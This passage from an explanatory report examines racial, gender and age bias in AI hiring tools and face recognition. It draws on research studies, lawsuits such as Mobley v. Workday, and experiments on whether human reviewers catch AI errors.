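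Gender bias in hiring can also run in the opposite direction to gender bias in pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven models whether they would hire each of 120 real, anonymised applicants, and at what salary. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, so the selection rate for men was about 0.87 times that for women. Most of the models still offered women less, with an overall gap of under 3 cents in the dollar. The paper grew out of a 2024 thesis, and the models it tested, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, are older than those tested by Castleman and colleagues.

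The researchers also tested two instructions an employer might use. Telling the models to be fair and uphold diversity did not reliably reduce the differences. Neither did asking for reasons, which also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Adding such an instruction could therefore change an employer's hiring considerably without making it fairer.

### Whether a name swap predicts real hiring

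The direction of bias in these experiments changed with the model, the job, the way the researchers signalled race or sex, and the question they asked. The results therefore do not support a general claim that AI screening favours white men, or that it now disfavours them. None of the models tested is among the strongest on sale today. An employer would have to test its own model with its own job descriptions, which Castleman and colleagues' method allows.

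A tool can pass a name-swap test and still disadvantage one group, because the test changes only the name and real groups of applicants differ in other ways. For example, a tool that deducts points for every career break will give Emily and Edward the same score if their résumés are otherwise identical. It may still reject more women than men in an actual pool, because more women have taken breaks to look after children. The test detects a direct response to the name but misses most proxies, which were the problem at Amazon.

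Castleman and colleagues compared two applicants at a time, whereas an employer ranks hundreds, may hide names from the software, and may apply its own cut-off. Real résumés are also messier. When the researchers repeated part of the study with anonymised résumés from Reddit, the models chose the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average.

Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, review 40 works on recruitment systems and describe the limits of what each kind of test can show. A good score on a company's private records is evidence of how well a tool performs that prediction task, but it does not show that the company hired better people. Clicks and applications are poor targets because they mix up who saw the job, who wanted it and who was qualified.

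A direct check would involve running the name swap on one tool and comparing that tool's real pass rates for qualified applicants from each group. None of the résumé experiments above does this. Finding a name effect in them is a good reason to investigate a product, but finding none does little to show that the product can be trusted.

### Human recruiters as the comparison

A biased tool may still be less biased than the recruiters it assists. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used the name swap to test human employers. They sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

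Like Wilson and Caliskan's, that experiment is dated. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large US Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent up to 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Black-sounding names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points from a base of about 25%, to roughly 0.9 times the base rate. The gap varied widely between companies, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost.

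These ratios are not directly comparable with the models' results. Employers in the field experiments could reply to both applicants or neither, while the models often had to choose between equally qualified applicants, and a forced choice magnifies a slight preference. The fair comparison is between outcomes for the same employer's applicant pool with and without the tool.

Some field evidence favours the software. Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci ran two experiments on recruitment for technology jobs, reported in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2023). When applicants learned that an AI would assess them, the gap between men's and women's application completion rates narrowed. The researchers' survey suggests that women expected less bias from the software than from a person. Showing human evaluators the AI's scores also closed a gap in their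 ratings that had disadvantaged women. The researchers calculated that the tool would have had to be substantially biased against women before it left the employer with fewer women than recruitment without AI.

This evidence covers one tool in one industry, so it does not show that automated screening is fair in general. It does suggest that removing the software may not remove the bias. An employer that drops a tool with a ratio of 0.85 and returns to recruiters with a ratio of 0.67 has made the bias worse.

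A small bias in a widely used hiring tool could do more harm than a large bias in a single personnel office. Someone rejected by a prejudiced recruiter at one company can apply to another, where the recruiter may have different prejudices or none. If both companies use the same model with the same settings, the second application is likely to fail for the same reason as the first.

### Mobley v. Workday

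In the most important American case on AI hiring, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. Other plaintiffs have joined, and the discrimination claims now cover race, sex, age and disability.

A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of bias than they may seem. By the plaintiffs' figures, about 7.6% of applications through Workday led to an offer in 2024. An applicant with that chance each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 probability of being rejected 100 times in a row. With a 3% chance each time, the probability would be about 1 in 21. Mobley's chances were therefore probably below average, but bias, crowded fields or a poor match with the jobs could each have produced the same record.

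Mobley did not apply to work for Workday, so he needed a legal basis for holding it responsible as a supplier. Federal discrimination law covers employment agencies and employers' agents as well as employers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Judge Rita Lin found nothing to show that Workday recruited candidates, so she rejected the argument that it was an employment agency. She accepted that it could be an agent, since its customers had plausibly handed it their traditional work of advancing and rejecting applicants.

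She also rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The remaining claim alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. The plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice behind it, and show that the practice caused it, but they do not have to prove a motive.

Workday's defence relies heavily on human review. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control and human oversight. It also said that the tools only compare applicants' qualifications with the employer's requirements, and that they were not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. The last point does not answer the allegation about proxies, because a tool can use a proxy for race without identifying anyone's race.

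The value of human oversight depends on which résumés a person opens. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, labels an applicant's fit as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A recruiter with 1,000 applicants and time to read 50 résumés may open only some of those labelled "strong". The recruiter would then choose everyone on the shortlist without having looked at the applicants below it. Lin took a similar view of the law, under which software can take part in a decision even if it cannot reject anyone automatically.

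On 16 May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, in which individuals opt in to a shared case. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and been denied "employment recommendations". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the applicants could proceed together at this stage even though they wanted different jobs at companies that may have used the tool differently. The shared question was whether the system disadvantaged older applicants.

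The standard at this stage is little more than plausibility, although news reports made the order sound like a victory on the evidence. Its only direct consequence was that potential members would receive notice of the case. Workday objected that there could be hundreds of millions of them. It said in its filings that about 1.1 billion applications had been rejected, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no basis for denying notice.

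Federal support for the theory has since weakened. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces these laws, had backed Mobley earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the guidance the agency cited was later deleted, and that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. That order leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs such as Mobley.

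In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact, and Lin rejected the argument on 6 March. HR Dive (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had interpreted the law as Workday did, so a higher court may have to settle the question. Lin's order also dismissed the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs try again.

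Judge Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 restored both. Maatman, Brown and Underwood set out the reasoning in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (2026). Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so the state's employment law can apply to that conduct even when the applicant lives elsewhere. Under that law, an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, and the plaintiffs do not first have to show that the employer is liable. The disability claim could rest on proxies such as medical leave. Lin threw out a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

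No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern which claims may proceed and who may bring them, and they mostly assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Duane Morris, the firm where Maatman and his co-authors practise, says the June decision is not a final ruling on the merits.

The dispute over evidence is only now beginning. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of people in the collective, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had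 switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

Comparing employers with and without the feature is sensible, but this sample is of little use for that because people join such a lawsuit after employers have rejected them, which leaves hardly any successes to compare. A better test would cover all applicants, including those hired, and check whether the gap between older and younger applicants widened where the feature was on. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and their expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. Nearly four years into the case, the age claim therefore lacks the figures needed to calculate a selection-rate ratio. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

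### An explicit age limit at iTutorGroup

In 2022, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a group of companies that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The lawsuit alleged that the companies had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant exposed the rule by applying twice with the same details but different dates of birth. The software rejected her immediately when she gave her real date of birth, but she received an interview offer when she gave a later one.

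The EEOC said that the rule had excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000, or at most about $1,800 per applicant, without admitting wrongdoing. The rule the EEOC described used two ages that someone had typed in and did not require artificial intelligence, although commentators often call this the first AI hiring settlement.

One pair of applications was enough to expose iTutorGroup's rule because the rule was absolute and used the date of birth directly. The same test would reveal little about a tool that lowers a score slightly for long experience, and nothing about one that reacts to a combination of details the applicant did not think to change. A person who reviewed iTutorGroup's rejections one at a time would only have confirmed that the software had applied the company's policy correctly. The company needed to delete the rule. A learned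 bias has no such rule to delete, and Amazon's engineers could not be sure they had removed it even though they could inspect every model they had built.

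## Racial differences in image and face recognition

Researchers can measure bias much more precisely in face recognition than in hiring, because they can check whether two photographs show the same person, but nobody can say for certain which of two applicants would have done a job better. They have found very large differences between racial groups in some face recognition systems and almost none in others. The size of the gap depends partly on a setting that the buyer chooses.

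### Three tasks and two kinds of error

People use "facial recognition" for three tasks. In labelling, software describes what an image shows, such as a dog, a beach or a woman, without identifying anyone. In verification, it compares a new photo with one stored photo of the person the user claims to be, as when a courier logs in to an app. In a search, it compares a face with many stored photos, such as police mugshots, and returns the most similar ones.

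Verification and search both rely on a similarity score. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. Someone chooses a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match. The software can make a false match, or it can fail to link two photos of the same person, which is called a false non-match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches.

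The harm each error does depends on the task. When a courier logs in, a false non-match locks the courier out, while a false match lets an impostor in. In a police search, a false match puts an innocent person under suspicion, while a false non-match leaves a culprit unidentified. People in a group with a high false-match rate might therefore log in to their own accounts easily but often be misidentified by shop cameras.

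### How one threshold gives groups different error rates

The two errors also have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting underexposes dark skin, and a badly adjusted camera catches very tall or short people at an angle. False matches occur even with excellent photos, because some algorithms rate strangers from one group as more similar to each other than strangers from another. The developer may have trained the algorithm on too few faces from the first group.

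A small shift in scores can greatly change the number of false matches. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and average 0.30 in group A and 0.35 in group B. With a threshold of 0.80, a false match in group A requires a score at least 5 standard deviations above the average, which occurs in about 3 pairs in 10 million. In group B it requires only 4.5, which occurs in about 34 pairs in 10 million. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, but false matches are always rare extremes, so a slight shift still changes their number a lot.

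A search multiplies the false match rate by the number of stored photos. A hypothetical shop compares every customer with a watchlist of 1,000 photos of suspected thieves. The chance of a false match in each comparison is one in a million for group A and ten in a million for group B. In a month, each group makes 10,000 innocent visits, and people who are on the list make another 20, all of which the system catches.

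| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per comparison | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Innocent visits that set off an alert | 10 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 20 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 67% | 17% |

An alert is right two times in three for people in group A, but only one time in six for people in group B. The guard sees the same message in both cases. If he has learned from group A that alerts are usually right, he will wrongly confront most of the people he stops from group B.

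The manager could raise the threshold until group B also had only 10 false alerts, but the system would then miss some real thieves. In practice, the gap also depends on who is on the watchlist. False matches mostly involve people who look alike, so, as NIST points out, the gap grows when both the stored photos and the people searched include the affected group.

### Google Photos and *Gender Shades*

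In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. When *Wired* tested the app in 2018, searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys found nothing, even in collections that included photos of these animals. *The New York Times* found in 2023 that searches for gorillas still failed.

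In effect, Google stopped the tool from using a few words. This was a sensible remedy, since no number of reviewers could have caught the insult across billions of private photos, and users lost very little. But outsiders could not tell from it whether the underlying software had become any better at recognising Black people.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, also concerned labelling. They gave commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and checked whether it labelled each person's sex correctly. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.7% for IBM and 34.5% for Face++. These figures measure errors in labelling sex, not in identifying people, though the 34.7% is often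 quoted as the error rate of face recognition.

*Actionable Auditing* (2019), a follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had quickly fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had rates of 31% and 22.5%. Publicity may explain why the companies named in the first study did better, but the follow-up could not rule out that they would have improved anyway.

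### What NIST found in 2019

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits *Gender Shades* with prompting NIST to measure such differences in face matching. For its 2019 study, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photos of 8.5 million people, and most showed differences between groups. In verification, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. False non-matches varied much less, often by a factor of less than three.

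Some algorithms developed in Asia did not show the gap between Asian and white faces, which supports the explanation about training photos. In searches, many algorithms produced more false matches for African American women, but the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate. An organisation buying such a system therefore did not have to choose between fairness and accuracy, but it had to check the results for each product.

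NIST still publishes results for each algorithm, and last updated its table of group differences in March 2025. It sets each algorithm's threshold to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, and compares only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. This is a demanding test, because such people are usually much harder to tell apart than randomly chosen strangers. The table lists the best and worst of 50 groups, since an acceptable average can hide a very bad rate for one group, such as older women from one region.

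Accuracy has improved greatly since 2019, but buyers do not benefit until they replace their old software. Grother of NIST lists the use of a "legacy algorithm" as a risk in slides that chart one developer's progress from 2017 to 2026.

### The software British police use

British police have been running that risk by searching about 19 million custody photos with software that the German company Cognitec released in 2020. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) reports a test of that version for the Home Office, the interior ministry. The test used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 police photos. The database included the volunteer in some searches. In the rest, every face the software returned belonged to somebody else.

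| Volunteer's ethnicity | Searches that returned a wrong person (threshold 0.8) | Searches that returned the right person (threshold 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. At 0.9, there were no false matches. The one remaining difference between groups was that the software found fewer of the Black people who were in the database.

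These ratios are rough. The test included 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, and 0.04% of all of them would be fewer than two, so the rate for white people depends on one or two searches. Each volunteer supplied about ten photos, so the 9.9% for Black women could come from as few as six of the 60 women, if each had a lookalike in the database who turned up every time. The differences are too large to dismiss as chance, but the test is too small to support a figure as precise as "a hundred times as likely".

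The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the test, a threshold of 0.9 found only about 92%, so the police evidently use a lower one. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully opposed a higher threshold, which reduced the bias, because it gave them fewer potential suspects. *The Guardian*, which published the story jointly, reported that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Many of the lost matches were presumably false, but some were probably real, since blurred camera footage scores lower than the volunteers' clear photos.

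The planned replacement, from the French company Idemia, did far better on the same photos. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds at which the software found every person in the database and made no false matches, so there was no difference between groups. At a threshold low enough to cause false matches in 5% of searches, the significant differences were by age. At a very high threshold, the software again found Black people less often.

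A perfect score on this test does not guarantee one in use. With no false matches in 3,914 searches, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.08% at 95% confidence. The national database is about 100 times larger than the test database, so if false matches grow in proportion, that upper limit becomes about 8% of searches. They may not grow in proportion, because some algorithms do not search by making separate comparisons. Still, the remaining racial gap in the best systems is small enough for a test of this size to miss, while the gap in the system police were using was roughly a hundredfold. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests of the new software early in 2026.

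Results from cameras that scan crowds also depend on settings. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in Cambridge notes that the system London's police tested in 2023 had no statistically significant differences by race, age or sex when its threshold was set to 0.6 or above.

### Pa Edrissa Manjang and Uber Eats

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in 2019. From 2020 the company's app required selfies, which it compared with his profile photo. On 30 April 2021 Uber Eats suspended him permanently and accused him of sharing his account. He later received a message that he had failed a face check, and the next day the company mentioned "continued mismatches". He replied that the algorithm was racist and asked for a person to look at the photos.

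The preliminary judgment *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (Employment Tribunals, 2022) records Uber's defence that people had made the mistake in a case usually described as one of biased software. Couriers could choose whether a computer or a human checked their selfies. According to Uber, Manjang had completed 43 checks. He passed all 36 for which he chose the computer and failed one of the seven for which he chose human reviewers. For that failure, in December 2020, at least two of three specialists would have had to decide that the selfie showed someone else. Uber later looked at the photo again and concluded that it was dark but probably did show him.

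Uber said that unusual log-ins in April 2021 then triggered the suspension. The support staff who answered his messages could not see the face-check records and sent standard replies. One reply said that the company had reviewed his account, but Uber could not later establish what review, if any, had taken place. Uber restored his access in September, after four and a half months, but did not tell him.

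Seven human checks are too few to show that the reviewers were worse than the software. Manjang's lawyers also disputed the records, saying they left out some of his photos. They added an alternative claim that human checks also discriminate, since people are known to have difficulty recognising faces of other races. Judge Frazer allowed the claim and refused to dismiss the case, because the records were "only one piece of the puzzle" and Uber had produced no documents about the log-ins.

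EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* announced a settlement in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether software or people had discriminated. In Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case*, Uber said its checks include "robust human review". By Uber's own account, human reviewers had wrongly failed the courier, and the appeal that should have corrected the mistake went to the wrong team.

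### Rite Aid's shop alerts

Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023) reports that Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in some of its shops from 2012 to 2020. The system compared camera images of everyone who came in with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people whom the company suspected of theft or other wrongdoing. When it found a match, it sent both photos to an employee's phone with an instruction, most often to approach the person and ask them to leave.

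The system formally included human review, because employees were to act only if they believed the match was right. According to the complaint by the FTC (2023), the US consumer protection agency, they had little information for judging this. The alerts generally did not show the similarity score, so a marginal match looked like a strong one. The training, which was supposed to last an hour or two, mostly covered how to operate the software and never how to compare faces. In one case, the system matched a Black woman to a photo that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair", and they called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the error. In another, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

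The company could have found many of the errors from its alert records, without comparing faces. Between December 2019 and July 2020, it had more than 5,000 alerts in shops over 100 miles from the shop that added the suspect. A photo uploaded in the Bronx set off more than 1,000 alerts within about two months, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of those alerts, and all the recorded outcomes were bad matches, but the photo stayed on the watchlist. A rule suspending any photo after ten bad matches would have prevented more errors than asking each employee to look more carefully.

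The FTC gives two reasons why the harm fell unevenly. First, Rite Aid used face recognition mainly in areas where white people were not the largest group. These areas had about 60% of the shops with face recognition, but only about 20% of all Rite Aid shops. Second, alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low scores, which made them more likely to be false. The evidence for the second reason is indirect, because Rite Aid did not keep the records needed to calculate a false-match rate for each group.

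The company rejected the allegations about face recognition, and no court tested them. It settled the case by accepting a five-year ban on using the technology for security.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that a search of the national database had matched him with camera footage of the burglar. Choudhury said that the man on film looked about 18 and had a bigger nose, lighter skin and no beard. He offered proof that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police still held him for nearly ten hours.

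Two people should have checked the match before the arrest. Under the procedure the Home Office describes, a trained operator examines the photos that the software returns and passes any confirmed match to an investigator, who examines it again and looks for other evidence. Thames Valley Police, which had requested the arrest, said it was based on "the investigating officers' own visual assessment" after the match. The force had earlier told the arrested man that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It apologised for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful.

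A second look at the face was a weak check because the software had picked Choudhury out of millions of photos for his resemblance to the burglar. An officer who also saw a resemblance learned very little, and the match may have made the resemblance more convincing, which is an example of automation bias. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) lists facts that did not depend on his face: he lived far from the crime, he had no convictions, and his photo was more than four years old. Gould is Choudhury's solicitor, so this is one side's account, but these points were easy to check. According to Choudhury, the officers who came to interview him said they could tell from the pictures that he was not the burglar. If so, people who looked properly could see the error, but nobody had looked properly before the arrest.

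Weeks earlier, the APCC, which represents England and Wales's elected police commissioners, had complained that police were using the software without adequate safeguards. Choudhury's photo was in the database only because police had wrongfully arrested him in 2021, when he was the victim of an attack. Police took another photo this time, and he fears it will lead to more false matches.

Nobody knows how often face recognition leads to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counted more than a dozen by June. These counts miss people who pleaded guilty or never learned that a face recognition search had led the police to them.

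### Corroboration rules and the case for searching

Police forces defend face searches as a source of leads. British forces run about 25,000 a month, and the Home Office says the searches also help identify missing and dead people. A tool that narrows 19 million photos to a few candidates can be very useful even if it is often wrong, as long as someone rules out the wrong candidates before anyone acts.

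In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues showed people the candidates that passport-screening software had selected and asked them to find the matching adult. Students made errors more than half the time, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. The study therefore supports review by trained specialists as a partial safeguard, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary investigators improve with practice.

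Evidence unrelated to the face can complete the identification. Suppose five people in a national database look so much like the burglar that even a good examiner would accept them all as matches, and one of them is guilty. If an innocent person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having had a phone near the crime that night, the chance that any of the four innocent lookalikes did is only about 0.4%. Another officer's opinion of the photos would be much less useful for telling the five apart.

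In 2024, Detroit's police settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, a Black man they had wrongly arrested after a face search. They agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a search result, or on a search followed directly by a witness picking the same person out of a line-up. The line-up restriction matters because a search can return someone who only looks like the culprit, and a witness will tend to pick that person from a group of strangers.

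In Britain, the Home Office responded to the NPL results by reissuing the existing training and guidance and asking the police inspectorate to examine the practice. The guidance had not protected Choudhury, although it already said that matches were "investigative leads only".

Police policy in Florence, Kentucky, also treated face recognition matches only as leads. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that a detective there relied on a match to have him arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit continue, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that usually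 protects American police officers from such claims. If that decision stands, officers who arrest someone on an uncorroborated match could be held personally liable.

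## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The wrongful arrests, false shop alerts and invented citations described so far all got past someone whose job was to check. These cases show that reviewers miss errors, but not how often, because errors that reviewers catch rarely become news stories or court cases. Researchers measure the rate by giving people AI advice that is right in some cases and wrong in others, and counting the errors they miss.

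A reviewer can fail by letting a wrong output pass or by spoiling a right one. Suppose a tool is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong outputs but also changes a share w of the right ones for the worse. Then

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces errors only if the tool's error rate, e, is larger than w/(c + w), where c is the share of errors the reviewer catches and w is the share of correct outputs she spoils. For a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 4% of correct outputs, the break-even error rate is 6.25%. She would lower a 20% error rate to about 11%, but raise a 2% error rate to nearly 5%. The third premise of the argument for review, that a reviewer would catch enough of the errors, therefore depends on the tool as well as the reviewer.

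### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when the officers accepted the face match for Alvi Choudhury. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it, such as when a recruiter never opens a good résumé that the software has labelled "low".

Experiments mostly measure commission errors. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when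 it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Both drops are partly due to the loss of good advice, because the comparison is with correctly advised cases rather than unaided ones.

A stricter measure counts only the cases where someone gave up a right answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement about 7% of the time, and earlier medical studies had found 6% to 11%. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall, so an office that looked only at average results could easily miss the errors the AI had introduced.

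Some groups follow wrong AI advice more often than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. The comparison adjusted for practice scores and for people's background in AI and beliefs about it. Cadets differ from the public in many other ways, so the result does not show that military training caused the difference.

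### Conditions that make it worse

Under time pressure, the pathologists relied more on the AI, and when it misled them their estimates ended up further from the truth. They did not, however, abandon correct judgements more often. Rosbach and colleagues report that other studies have found conflicting results on whether hurried people rely on automation more or less.

The difficulty of checking has a clearer effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables with a suggested value for each, and marked the value correct or incorrect. The suggestions were presented as an AI's, but the researchers had written them. The source table and the rules for reading it were on the same screen.

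People caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, so they missed about one in five even with the right answer in front of them. When spotting the error required applying the rules, they caught only 31%. Similarly, office checkers can catch a misquoted number by comparing it with the source, but a real court case cited for something it does not say is harder to catch.

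Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong. They made fewer corrections and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as evidence that people correct AI less when correcting takes effort. It does not mention that the extra work also discouraged people from "correcting" values that were already right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, though this advantage disappeared in a fuller statistical model. An employer could drop the requirement to raise a low catch rate, but would also get more false corrections.

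Neither accuracy figure is impressive. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected every suggestion without looking would have been 57% accurate.

Rare errors may be the hardest to study, because errors in laboratory studies are usually frequent. 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, as were more than half of the scored emissions figures. A reviewer of a good tool might see one error in 100 outputs. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They could then offer to pay to use the tool, and would receive 50 cents if it succeeded. People who had seen one failure offered 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five offered 21. It makes sense to rely more on a better tool, but if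 people also check it less, the errors that remain are more likely to get through.

Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel".

Language models add fluent explanations, which can give a reviewer something to check but can also make a wrong answer sound as though someone has already checked it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that confident prose makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. There is better evidence that explanations fail to protect people. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's biased answers often left doctors' own diagnoses no better, or made them worse, and showing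 the doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are too imprecise to say how large the effect was. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### Biased advice in a hiring experiment

These experiments test whether people notice wrong answers, not bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would correct a racially biased hiring tool. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of the participants they recruited online.

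In each scenario, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic depending on the participant's group, and the fifth lacked the qualifications. All five were men. Names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student union, indicated race. Wilson and colleagues used other people's ratings to pick four work histories of similar quality. The jobs were either well paid, such as construction manager, or low paid, such as housekeeper.

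Every participant first chose without advice. They then did three more rounds in random order, with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral in one, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third. The moderate bias copied the preferences that three real language models had shown in a simulation. Under severe bias, the tool recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Participants had to choose three people, and the analysis dropped any round in which they picked the unqualified candidate, so every remaining selection had two people of one race and one of the other. The table shows how often the majority was white in selections for the well-paid jobs.

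| Advice | Recommendations that favoured white candidates | Choices that favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

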